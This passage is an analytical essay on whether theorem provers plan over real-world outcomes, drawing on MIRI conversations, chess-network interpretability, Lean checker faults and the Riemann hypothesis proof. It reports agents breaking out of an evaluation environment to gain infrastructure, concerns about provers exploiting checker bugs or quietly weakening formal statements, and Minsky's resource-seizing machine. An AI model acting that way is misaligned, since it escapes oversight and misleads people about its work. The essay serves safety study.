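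Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, call this a world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) gives MuZero as an example of an agent that has one. The "world" in MuZero's model is a game, so a learned model need not describe anything physical. Green's axioms do describe something physical, although they were not learned. If a prover had a network that predicted what Lean would return, perhaps to save the time of running each tactic, it would have a learned model, but not a model of the physical world. Lean would also catch any wrong predictions before they reached a finished proof.

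### Choosing among candidates and steering a changing system

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. In selection, a process produces a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries another. A bad candidate does no harm to later ones, and only the final output matters. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It takes a single path, each correction affects which corrections are possible later, and the full result is known only when it is too late to change it. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with a device that can teleport you to any point in space and back, which would let you find the target by looking in one place after another.

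A prover can try any proof state it can reach and then backtrack without consequence, so proof search is mostly selection. Feedback on an unfinished proof is poor because nobody knows yet whether the remaining statements can be proved. But Demski allows for imperfect feedback in selection, and counts searching through possible moves in a game as selection.

A whole chess program both searches and acts. It plays one real game, in which it can't take back a move, and chooses each move by searching through many imagined games. Demski considers this the best known way to build a powerful controller, and people imagine a dangerous AI in roughly the same way, as a system that searches through plans and then acts. The search can do only as well as its model allows, but the system's success depends on what really happens. A prover working on primes also searches, but it doesn't have to act on the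 result. It finishes when it has a proof, and no later event can make that proof fail.

Demski thinks that a guided missile can use a simple model of the world to track its target and steer by formula, without searching (though he wasn't sure how actual missiles work). A tree-search prover, by contrast, searches without modeling the world. The fact that a system searches is therefore weak evidence about whether it has a world model, and people worried about planning over real-world outcomes have to look for both.

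Demski also points out the complication that a good search algorithm has to decide what to try next, and every trial uses processing time it can't get back. In this sense, a prover with an hour of computing time is steering its own search, and it has only one chance to use the hour well. To do that, it may need to estimate which proof states are promising. Such an estimate is still about proofs, unless the prover also begins to predict how busy its computer will be.

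Demski ends up suspecting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, but admits to being somewhat confused about this. Proof search is a good example of why, since it can be described from the inside as a choice among formal objects and from the outside as a physical machine that heats up and changes its memory until the memory contains a proof.

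Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system from the outside, as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much broader set of starting points, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. One example is a team building a house. If someone takes down a wall at night, the team puts it up again the next day. Another is a program that finds the square root of two by improving an estimate step by step. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it, and the program arrives at the same answer.

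Flint treats the program as a physical computer, whose configurations are arrangements of atoms, so that the analysis covers the whole system and not just an inert part of it. A running prover could qualify too. If somebody deleted part of its search tree, it could repeat that part of the search and still find a proof. On this view, every prover's success is a physical outcome, because a region of computer memory ends up in one of a few special states.

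Proof search can meet Flint's definition and still differ from planning over real-world outcomes, because the definition doesn't require a system to represent anything. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets it without representing the valley, and a growing tree meets it too. Similarly, a prover can push its memory towards a certain state without having any representation of memory.

The definition does offer a way to test for such a representation from outside. Flint measures a system's robustness by the kinds and sizes of disturbances it can absorb. The square-root program can cope with a changed estimate and almost nothing else. A robot that is supposed to get the ball to the bottom of the valley can also lift it over a barrier. To test a prover, one could interfere with something outside the proof, for example by filling the disk it writes to. A tree-search prover would crash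 or stall. An agentic prover might find the problem, delete some files and carry on, which would be good evidence that it models the computer as well as the theorem. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a programmer may have written a fixed routine for full disks.

### Could a theorem save the world?

If theorem provers need no model of the world, people could perhaps use a very strong one to solve AI safety. Someone put this idea to MIRI's researchers in early March 2022, in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*. This was a public question session with participants in those conversations, including Yudkowsky and Ngo, which MIRI had announced in its *February 2022 Newsletter*.

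The anonymous questioner didn't see why Yudkowsky thought that any AI able to do world-saving alignment research must be dangerous. Part of that research is "inner alignment", the problem of making sure that a system trained for one purpose doesn't end up pursuing another. To the questioner, this looked like a mathematics problem. If people could state it precisely, the questioner thought, a powerful enough prover could solve it without knowing anything about the universe or about us.

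Yudkowsky replied that if humans could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, we would be much closer to survival than we are. The questioner asked whether the idea failed because people couldn't state the theorem, because a proof wouldn't help much, because the search for the proof was dangerous, or for some other reason.

The fullest answer came from Nate Soares, also of MIRI. He considered a function f that takes a description of which actions lead to which outcomes and returns an action. It is easy to prove that some f always picks the best action when the description is correct, but the proof is useless because one such f just compares every possible action, which no real computer could do. It might be very hard to prove that some f finds a fairly good action with limited computation. Soares argued that even this proof would not be enough, because it would guarantee a good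 action only if somebody supplied a correct description, and much of the hard work lies in making that description.

Soares gave several reasons why writing down a world-saving theorem is hard. Nobody knows the exact laws of the universe. A planner that knew them would still need a much coarser description, since it can't reason about every particle. Even with a good coarse description, it would be difficult to work out an action's consequences and judge whether they are good. Someone who could do all this would have solved alignment and much of the problem of building a capable AI. Soares thought that by the time people could write down the kind of theorem they usually hope for, they could probably build a safe system directly, though he didn't claim that no world-saving theorem exists.

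In another reply, Yudkowsky (apparently, since the question was put to him) considers an AI that must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate, and must invent and build whatever technology it needs to do so. He asks how anyone would state a theorem that the AI will succeed without destroying the world, and says that anyone who could state it would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI".

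The theorem might begin, "There is a program such that, if this laboratory runs it, then within a year…" Completing it requires mathematical definitions of a strawberry, of two strawberries having the same cells, and of the world not having been destroyed. It is even harder to write axioms that imply what will happen in the laboratory once it runs the program, including what its staff and suppliers will do. Green had trouble writing such axioms even for a problem involving a ramp and a box.

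The questioner objected that they had a more modest theorem in mind, one that would let people build an AI that reliably did what they had specified, even if it made the strawberries and destroyed the world in the process. The questioner said this would be progress because people couldn't reliably give an AI any chosen goal, not even maximizing paperclips. The objection has some force. A theorem that a certain kind of program never creates a rival optimizer while it runs would be about programs, like the one about the half adder, and stating it might not require a description of the world. Soares's argument applies when someone wants to use such a theorem to get good results in the real world.

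The argument is mostly reassuring about provers because it places the difficulty outside the proof search, in a description of the world that somebody else has to provide. According to the strawberry reply, the danger of the search itself is a small part of the problem and doesn't matter next to the difficulty of stating the theorem. But if people did write an adequate description of the world, a strong prover could use it to find real-world plans, as QA3 did for its robot.

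Since 2022, language models have acquired a great deal of informal knowledge about which actions lead to which outcomes, and many provers now contain a language model. This knowledge is not a set of axioms that a theorem could use, but it weakens the earlier assumption that people would have to write the description of the world themselves.

### What the network knows and what the search uses

A network pretrained on much of the internet and then trained on proofs contains information about computers, offices and people. In a tree-search prover, it receives a proof state and returns a tactic. Its information about offices may have no effect on which tactic it returns, and unused information doesn't make the prover's search a search over physical outcomes.

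But some of that knowledge may affect the proof. If a theorem has symbols called "ramp" and "box", a language model may try a useful axiom early because of what it has learned about how ramps are used. We could test this by replacing the names with meaningless ones, which would make no difference to Green's QA3. If the language-model prover then takes longer or fails, the familiar names were helping it. It would have been using knowledge of the world in its proof search, but to guess which tactic would succeed, not to bring about anything in a room.

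Renaming can't show whether the network looks ahead or, like the Pong player, just repeats what has worked before. Its behaviour might look the same either way, so researchers have to examine what happens inside the network.

### Looking for plans inside a network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this for Leela Chess Zero. They removed the tree search and studied only the network that rates moves, which plays strong chess on its own. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal values, or activations, for each of the 64 squares. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The network outputs only the first move. If it finds that move by looking ahead, its choice should depend on information about h4 before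 any piece has moved there.

The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't, so that simple rules of thumb would be less likely to explain Leela's answers. They then ran three kinds of test.

In one experiment, researchers made a small change to a position, such as adding a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations for a single square from the changed position into a run on the original. Copying the square where the third move would land, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. In one layer, it lowered the odds of the correct move by enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Excluding the squares involved in the change and the first move, even the most influential other square had a much smaller effect on average.

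They also found a component that often passed information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations, counting each player's move as a turn. It was right 92% of the time.

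Together, these results are more convincing than any one of them alone. Reading a future move from the activations shows that the information is there, and the interventions show that the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues claim this only for certain positions, and they chose hard puzzles to find it. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies a lot between positions.

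A Sokoban agent studied by Bush and colleagues is further from AlphaZero. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The agent learned the game without a built-in planner or an explicit model of what its moves do. It still forms plans internally, and the researchers could steer it by altering those plans. A system may therefore differ from the Pong player even if its design includes neither a planner nor a model.

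Finding look-ahead doesn't settle how a system will behave, either. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that Leela would have made if it had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the network had the right move at an intermediate layer but gave a different one as its final answer. The tests from the earlier study showed look-ahead working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safe, quiet moves, while most of the solutions involved giving up a piece. When the researchers pushed the network's activations against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. So a network can plan and then act on something else, and a full account of it has to include whatever determines its final output.

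The same methods would suit the network inside a prover. One could take two proof states that differ only in an assumption that becomes useful at the third tactic, copy activations from one to the other, and see whether the choice of first tactic changes. This would be harder with proofs than with chess puzzles, because a puzzle has one winning line but a theorem may have many proofs. If the network is looking ahead along a different proof from the one being tested, the test won't detect it. A language model can also write down a plan before it starts the proof, in which case part of the lookahead is in the text.

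A positive result would be evidence of planning over proof states. To find planning over the world, researchers would have to look for different information, such as what the computer will do after a command or how a reader will react to the proof. A network trained on the internet probably contains plenty of this information, so finding it in the activations would be weak evidence that the network uses it to plan. Researchers would have to remove or alter the information and check whether the network chose a different tactic, and whether that change depended on what the network had predicted would happen outside the proof.

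## Checking what the goal refers to

A prover could predict what will happen on its computer and still have no preference about it. To tell whether it plans over real-world outcomes, we also need to know what its goal refers to. An instruction such as "prove the Riemann hypothesis" can express at least three goals:

- validity: the search should end with a valid proof of the formal statement
- acceptance: the checker should output "accepted"
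- solution: the world should contain a solved problem

Only the goal of finding a valid proof is wholly about the formal system. The axioms and rules determine whether a string of symbols is a valid proof, and no event can change that. Acceptance is an event in a computer, so a power cut can prevent it, and a software fault can cause it even when the proof is invalid. The goal of solving a problem also involves people, who need to have the proof, trust it and perhaps understand it.

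| What happens | Valid proof found? | Checker accepts? | Problem solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prover finds a proof and everything works | yes | yes | yes, once people have it |
| The disk fills up before the check | yes | no | no |
| A fault makes the checker accept nonsense | no | yes | no |
| The formal statement contains a mistake | yes | yes | no |
| Somebody else publishes a proof first | no | no | yes |

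When everything works, one proof satisfies all three goals, so a prover's successes don't reveal which goal it has.

The last column is partly a matter of degree. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read. The checks established that the code proves the statement, but Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that they don't explain the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. The release therefore provided a valid proof but left most of the work of understanding why the hypothesis is true.

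A simple tree-search prover runs the checker on each candidate and stops when one passes. It doesn't predict the checker's output as a future event or compare ways of causing it, so stopping at an accepted proof doesn't show that the prover's goal is to make the checker accept one.

A single invalid proof that the checker accepts is weak evidence that the prover's goal is to get proofs accepted. If a prover is rewarded for each accepted proof, a tactic that triggers a fault in the checker is rewarded as much as a valid one, so training will reinforce it. The prover could then exploit the fault without representing the checker at all, much like Arbital's Pong player.

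### Minsky's machine

The best-known story about a machine with a mathematical goal is credited to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. The 2003 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* says Minsky "once suggested" that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The textbook gives no date or occasion, so it is only second-hand evidence that the story is his.

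*Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on a website for alignment research, is more cautious. It says the idea "possibly" originated with Minsky and refers readers to a longer discussion in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a larger version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the machine turns the whole solar system into "computronium", meaning matter arranged for computing (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

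The machine in the story predicts that it would be more likely to find a proof if it had more computers. It can get them by taking resources from people, and its goal gives no weight to what those people lose. It doesn't need a built-in desire for power to do this, because resources help with almost any goal that concerns the future. Writers on AI risk call this pattern instrumental convergence.

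The reasoning doesn't work for every goal that "solve the Riemann hypothesis" might express. If the goal is only a test of whether a candidate proof is valid, extra computers don't make any candidate better. They become useful if the machine ranks possible futures, for instance by how likely it is to find a valid proof in each. "Valid" still has its purely mathematical meaning, but the ranking also depends on an event, the machine finding a proof.

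A machine with the acceptance goal would probably tamper with the checker, since that is often the easiest way to make it print "accepted". Tampering doesn't require supercomputers, though the machine might later seek resources to stop anyone from repairing the checker. The story therefore fits the solution goal best. This makes it more troubling than a story about cheating, because mathematicians have the solution goal too, although unlike the machine they also care about other things.

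The story also requires the machine to need more computers than it already has, and to have an open action space in which it can buy, build or steal them. A tree-search prover couldn't get more computers whatever its goal, because it can only choose tactics.

### What happened when AI took on the hypothesis

That last assumption was false for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis with far less computing power than the story describes, so a theorem can be extremely hard without requiring a machine that seizes resources.

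But Minsky's suggestion was about what a machine might do if it had the goal of solving the problem and was free to gather whatever it needed. The proof didn't test such a machine. Alpöge guided the work for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which he describes steering the two of them to the right starting point before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Because a person chose the direction, we can learn little from the result about what Minsky's machine would do.

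An earlier attempt was closer to Minsky's set-up. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a staff member who is not a mathematician told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of programs. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where they should if the hypothesis is true, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

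Claude had the instruction from the story and general tools, but it did not prove the hypothesis. Anthropic's account describes no attempt to obtain more computers. Claude offered to write up the partial result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The staff member mainly encouraged Claude, because it doubted that it could make progress. If a machine ranked futures only by whether they contained a proof of the hypothesis, the 67.2% result would have mattered to it only as a step towards one. Claude's behaviour looks more like that of a researcher with an assignment. This is a single case, though, and Anthropic, which built Claude, chose to publish it.

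Other agents have behaved more like Minsky's machine. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated an OpenAI evaluation that mistakenly gave agents tasks with no legitimate solution. Hundreds of the agents broke out of their test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents worked hard to get better internet infrastructure for themselves, often on the grounds that it might be generally useful. The tasks weren't theorems, but agentic provers also have general tools, so seeing an agent behave well on one theorem is limited reassurance.

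Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the November proof. He called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", because people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. He worried that the methods behind the proof should work for anything that one can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. Williams raises the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed for such a proof doesn't generalise far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding. They disagree about how far the ability to find such proofs transfers to other domains, and Yudkowsky could be right about that even if no prover ever had a goal like the one in Minsky's story.

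### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A prover can fully achieve the validity goal without solving the problem people had in mind. The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero is a complex number with real part 1/2.

Someone translating the Riemann hypothesis into Lean could make several mistakes. If they forgot to exclude the trivial zeros, the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part isn't 1/2. A prover could then search forever for a proof. If they wrote only that some zero has real part 1/2, the statement would be true, but mathematicians proved it more than a century ago. And if they added two contradictory assumptions, the statement would be true because nothing could satisfy both, and a proof might take one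 line. The kernel would correctly accept proofs of the last two statements.

People had guarded against this in Alpöge's case by writing the formal statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on a project that added a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that experts had vetted that statement carefully and that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

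The risk is greater when a language model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warned that models sometimes rewrite a problem as an easier one without proving the two equivalent. A model might do this because it misread the question, or because training rewarded it for finishing proofs. The kernel's output is the same in both cases. The model has also chosen part of its own goal test, so "it only looks for valid proofs" no longer fully describes what it can select.

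### When a checker accepts nonsense

Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that gets the kernel to accept a proof of False can get it to accept any theorem and its negation. A single fault of this kind means the kernel's acceptance no longer shows that a proof is valid.

People found several such faults in 2026, often with help from AI. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found one while working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to make the system accept bad proofs. The kernel bug mentioned at the beginning came to light a few days later, in July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about what happens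 when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the exploit.

Running a second, independent checker adds protection. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, their errors were unrelated, and nobody was looking for those errors, both would accept only one bad proof in a trillion. But someone looking for errors may find one in each checker. According to The Lean Language Reference, a checker called nanoda didn't share the fault behind the Collatz "disproof", but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that fault and a different one in nanoda.

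A fault can also be outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short, meaningless "proof" that Lean displayed with the marks of a checked theorem because of a fault in how it handled pieces of text. So "accepted" can refer to several events, such as the kernel's check succeeding or a tick appearing on a screen, and a system that aims at acceptance could aim at any of them.

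Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that Lean's developers responded to these faults by encouraging people to write more checkers, and that a public comparison now lists 36. He considered the real fix to be a verified checker, which comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

Breitner's first attempt was a checker that justified each step as it went. It treated every Lean expression as standing for a set, and whenever it simplified one expression to another, it had to prove that both stood for the same set. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made the checker too slow to be practical. He later created con-leche, a verified checker that became one of the programs people used to check the Riemann proof. Another of those programs, con-ron, is also verified.

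Both guarantees depend on set theory being consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. They don't cover a wrongly stated theorem or a fault in the computer that runs the checker. People also ran the checks on an inert export of Alpöge's proof, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

Verified checkers are less likely to accept invalid proofs. A system whose goal is to have its proofs accepted then has less to gain from cheating, but its goal is unchanged. If someone later connected it to a weaker checker, it could again benefit from submitting invalid proofs that pass.

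In 2026, some people worried that AI agents might secretly look for a fault in a checker and exploit it instead of finding a proof. Breitner called this concern theoretical. As of early December, he had not seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, though he had seen publicity stunts that made it look that way. He is well placed to notice because he works on Lean and reviewed the fix for the fault behind the Collatz "disproof". But this is one expert's observation, and it wouldn't include exploits that nobody noticed.

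It also leaves open why agents haven't tried. They might have the validity goal, or they might have the acceptance goal and find honest proofs easier than new faults in Lean. To help separate these explanations, researchers could give an agent a false statement to prove, let it discover a known fault in a sealed-off copy of Lean, and see whether it submits a fake proof or reports the fault. If it submitted a fake proof, it would at least be willing to settle for acceptance. If it reported the fault, it might have the validity goal, or it might have predicted that people would inspect its work.

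### Plans that someone else carries out

A system that cannot act can still produce dangerous output if its search selected that output for its effects. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation between the writer Raemon and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes this argument about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions.

If all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by how likely they are to work, Wentworth argues, most of the plans that might work would involve gathering resources and relying on consequentialist planners, because these are effective ways to get hard things done. Most ways of gathering resources are also bad for people. Human values are complicated, and a plan won't be compatible with them unless the search selects for that. An oracle could therefore return a harmful plan from the top of the list without having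 any goals of its own. People could inspect its plans first, but they might not recognise the harmful ones, and they might have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Wentworth thinks the danger comes from the difficulty of the search, not from the AI that decides or acts.

In a comment, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks, from winning a chess game to taking over the galaxy. The argument kept the same form, but it clearly failed for chess, and he guessed that it also failed for solving the Riemann hypothesis. He asked what made curing cancer different.

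One commenter replied that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world, and that a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis because it is isolated, though hard. Another said it is easy to make sure that a program outputs only chess moves or only steps of a proof. Others objected that a general AI asked to win at chess might drug or blackmail its opponent. Ngo answered that a highly agentic AI might misbehave on almost any task, but that this is little evidence about whether the first AI able to do a task has to be highly agentic.

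We can test whether a search selects for real-world effects by comparing two candidates that differ in their effects. If one plan would cure cancer and another wouldn't, a search for a cure should prefer the first for that reason, even if the AI never carries out either plan. Now suppose a theorem has two valid proofs, one that would inspire a new branch of engineering and one that nobody would ever read. The kernel accepts both, and an ordinary proof search might favour one because it is shorter or easier to find, but not because of its effect on engineering.

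A plan also differs from a finished formal proof in that it can leave decisions for later. A comment on the conversation argues that reality is too chaotic for anyone to write out a complete plan for a hard project, because the plan would need a branch for every possible surprise. A useful plan therefore includes a reasoner that observes what happens and decides what to do next, and people then have to worry about that reasoner's goals.

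Wentworth's argument can still apply to a proof search in a few circumstances. Two of these, discussed earlier, are when the search is for proofs about Green's robot, which contain plans, and when people reward the prover for proofs they like.

Faulty checkers are a less obvious case. Suppose that one in a billion of the candidates a prover tries is a valid proof, and one in a trillion is nonsense that the checker accepts because of a fault. About 99.9% of accepted proofs will then be valid. For a harder theorem, valid proofs might be as rare as one in a quadrillion. If the checker accepts nonsense at the same rate, only about 0.1% of accepted proofs will be valid. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Wentworth's point that as the task gets harder, a larger share of what passes the test is something nobody wanted. The consequences are much milder here, because a fake proof misleads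 people about mathematics, while following a bad plan for curing cancer could be disastrous.

The argument applies most directly to a system that has to get a theorem proved by whatever means it can. Such a system chooses how many copies of itself to run, which papers to download and when to ask a person for help, and it may make these choices for their real-world effects. The kernel's check doesn't depend on those effects, but it covers only the finished proof, so it is no evidence about how the system made its choices.

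## Checking which actions the search can choose

A prover might model its surroundings and have preferences about them but, unlike the machine in Minsky's story, have no action that affects them. The relevant check is whether its action space is closed (a rulebook fixes what every action does) or open (actions can have effects nobody listed). A closed action space can still be large.

### Infinitely many tactics

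Suppose the theorem is that some whole number is greater than 100. To prove it, a prover can supply an example. If it supplies 101, it then has to prove that 101 is greater than 100, which is easy. If it supplies 7, the statement left to prove is false and the prover has to backtrack. It could supply any other number, or an expression like 50 × 3, so nobody could list all the actions available at this step.

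A chess program can list its legal moves, but a theorem prover has an unlimited supply of tactics. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) counts this among the main differences between proof search and game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. The unlimited supply also makes failure less informative, because if every tactic the prover has sampled fails, those failures don't show which of the remaining ones to try.

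Much of the variety comes from the expressions that go with a tactic. *GamePad* (2018), a training environment for the Coq proof assistant (now Rocq), sorts tactics into only 23 kinds, but people can give a tactic any expression they make up. GamePad's baseline models avoided this by choosing only among assumptions already in the proof state.

All these actions have the same kind of effect, a change to the proof state. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) defines a tactic so that proving the statements it leaves is always enough to prove the one it replaced. This is true whichever number the prover supplies in the example, so the prover's action space is infinite but closed.

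Designers can also restrict the actions. The prover in *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (2019) is limited by a fixed grammar to a few dozen tactics with limited settings. Its tactic for supplying an example accepts only a name from the current proof state, so it can't supply 101 directly. *Nazrin* (2026) describes a set of Lean tactics that each have a finite number of settings and don't accept arbitrary numbers or text. Proofs built from these tactics can still contain any number, and the set is meant to be sufficient to prove every valid Lean theorem.

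Counting a system's actions can't show whether its action space is closed, because a finite action space can be open. For example, a prover that could also email its latest lemma to a thousand mathematicians would have only one more action, but nobody could list everything the recipients might do.

### Commands, and proofs that run code

A command line accepts strings of text, as a tactic interface does, but one string might delete a folder, another might rent a server and charge it to somebody's credit card, and another might message a stranger. The effect of a command also depends on where it runs. Deleting a folder called "old" might free some space or destroy the only copy of a thesis, and nobody can tell which from the manual for the delete command.

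*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computers through windows and buttons, notes that some of their processing steps are not purely internal. An agent may have to interact with its environment to observe it, and a tool can return information and carry out actions in the same step. A tree-search prover also gets information when it tries a tactic, but apart from using time and memory, it changes only its own record of the search.

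Lean's action space can be closed or open, depending on how a prover uses it. Tactics are programs, and people can write new ones, so a proof file could contain a tactic that proves the statement p from the assumption hp and then deletes a folder. A prover's action space is closed if it can only pick from a fixed list of ordinary tactics, but if it can write whole Lean files, the space is open unless something else closes it.

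The Lean Language Reference recommends a program called comparator for checking proofs that might be malicious, including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed. Somebody first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an environment meant to stop code from affecting the rest of the machine. Checkers outside the sandbox examine only the exported proof term.

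This isolates the check itself well, because a proof term can't run commands. But the manual lists the sandbox's security among the remaining assumptions. Saying that a prover "only writes Lean" is therefore not enough to show that its action space is closed. It's also necessary to state where the Lean code runs and what it can access.

### Listing the channels

One can check a prover by listing every channel through which its output can change anything outside the proof state, then asking whether the search takes each change into account when it chooses an action.

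| Channel | What it can change | Sign that the search takes the change into account |
|---|---|---|
| running time | how long people wait and how much electricity the computer uses | it prefers a branch because it will take fewer seconds |
| saved lemmas | how later searches go | it proves a lemma that only a later theorem needs |
| the finished proof | what readers believe and do | it prefers one valid proof because of how readers will react |
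| code inside a proof file | whatever the machine lets that code reach | it picks a tactic for something the tactic does besides proving statements |
| a command line | files, accounts and people the machine can contact | it chooses a command because of what will happen to them |

A prover always has some channel to the outside world, because even the simplest one takes time and produces something that people may read. It can also have more channels than its designer expects. For example, a log file is a channel if another program reads it, and so is an error message that leads an engineer to restart the computer.

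### Having effects and being chosen for them

In his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that AI research on alignment might be less dangerous than it sounded because it belonged to "solving intellectual problems" rather than "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky replied that every AI output "effectuates outcomes in the world". He said that if a powerful unaligned mind has outputs that can start dangerous chains of events, it doesn't matter whether the comments in its code describe the task as an intellectual problem.

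Proofs can have real-world effects. A proof that an encryption method is weak might lead a bank to replace it, or a thief to attack the bank first. But a prover could find that proof in exactly the way it finds a proof about primes, and the consequences for the bank would play no part in its choice of tactics.

Whether a search selects for an effect matters because a search can find very rare things. Suppose one in a million candidate proofs would, through some fault, shut down the computer next door. A prover that tries a thousand candidates without selecting for this effect has about a 0.1% chance of trying one that causes a shutdown. A search that selects for the effect could examine many millions of candidates and return one that has it. Both could cause a shutdown through the same fault, but the first would do so only by accident.

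Yudkowsky also said that an intellectual problem is dangerous when solving it requires a powerful mind to think about domains where dangerous strategies are then easy to find. For example, a system might need to think about computer security to prove a theorem about a network, and could later use what it had learned for something else. The distinction between having effects and being chosen for them doesn't address this danger. It answers only the narrower claim that proof search must be planning over real-world outcomes because its output reaches the world.

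Another test for selection is to change what an action does and check whether the system chooses differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, their way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. If an engineer made a lamp light up whenever a tree-search prover used a certain lemma, the prover would go on using the lemma as before. If the engineer instead changed which statements the lemma left to prove, the search would reach different proof states and the prover would choose differently. By this definition, the prover is an agent with respect to proof states but not with respect to the lamp.

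A weakness of the lamp test is that a system can't adapt to a change it has no way of learning about. An agentic prover might ignore the lamp only because nobody mentioned it. A fairer test would tell the prover that using the lemma charges ten dollars to a stranger's card, and check whether it looks for another proof. A tree-search prover can't be told this, because its only inputs are proof states.

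Selection can also happen during training, before the search begins. If engineers reward a prover for finishing quickly, training will favour tactics that run quickly. The prover then has this habit because of its effect on running time, even if it never estimates how long a tactic will take. Like the Pong player's responses, the habit may stop working when conditions change.

### The cost of thinking

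The best argument for calling proof search real-world action is that it takes time to run. Demski points out that a search can't recover the processing time it uses. This applies to every choice of branch, and a prover that prefers quick branches is choosing partly by a physical consequence.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a theory of such choices. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat a step of search as a decision in the same sense as an action in the world. The "metareasoning" of the title is reasoning about which reasoning to do. In the notation that Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, uses to summarise a chapter of their later book, the value of a computation S is:

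V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|), where Δ(S) = U(α_S) − U(α)

α is the action the agent would take if it stopped thinking now, and α_S is the one it would take after doing S. U measures how good an action's result is. |S| is the time S takes, and TC is the loss from that delay. The value of thinking is how much it improves the agent's next action, minus the loss from the delay. Since the agent can't know the improvement beforehand, it uses an average over the possible results.

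Suppose a robot is about to take a route worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point for each second of delay. Four more seconds of thought have a 30% chance of finding a route worth 70. The average improvement is 0.3 × 20, or 6 points, so the computation is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points and the robot should think. If the chance were only 10%, the computation would be worth 2 − 4 = −2 points, and the robot should set off. If thinking can't change the robot's choice of route, it can only lose points through delay.

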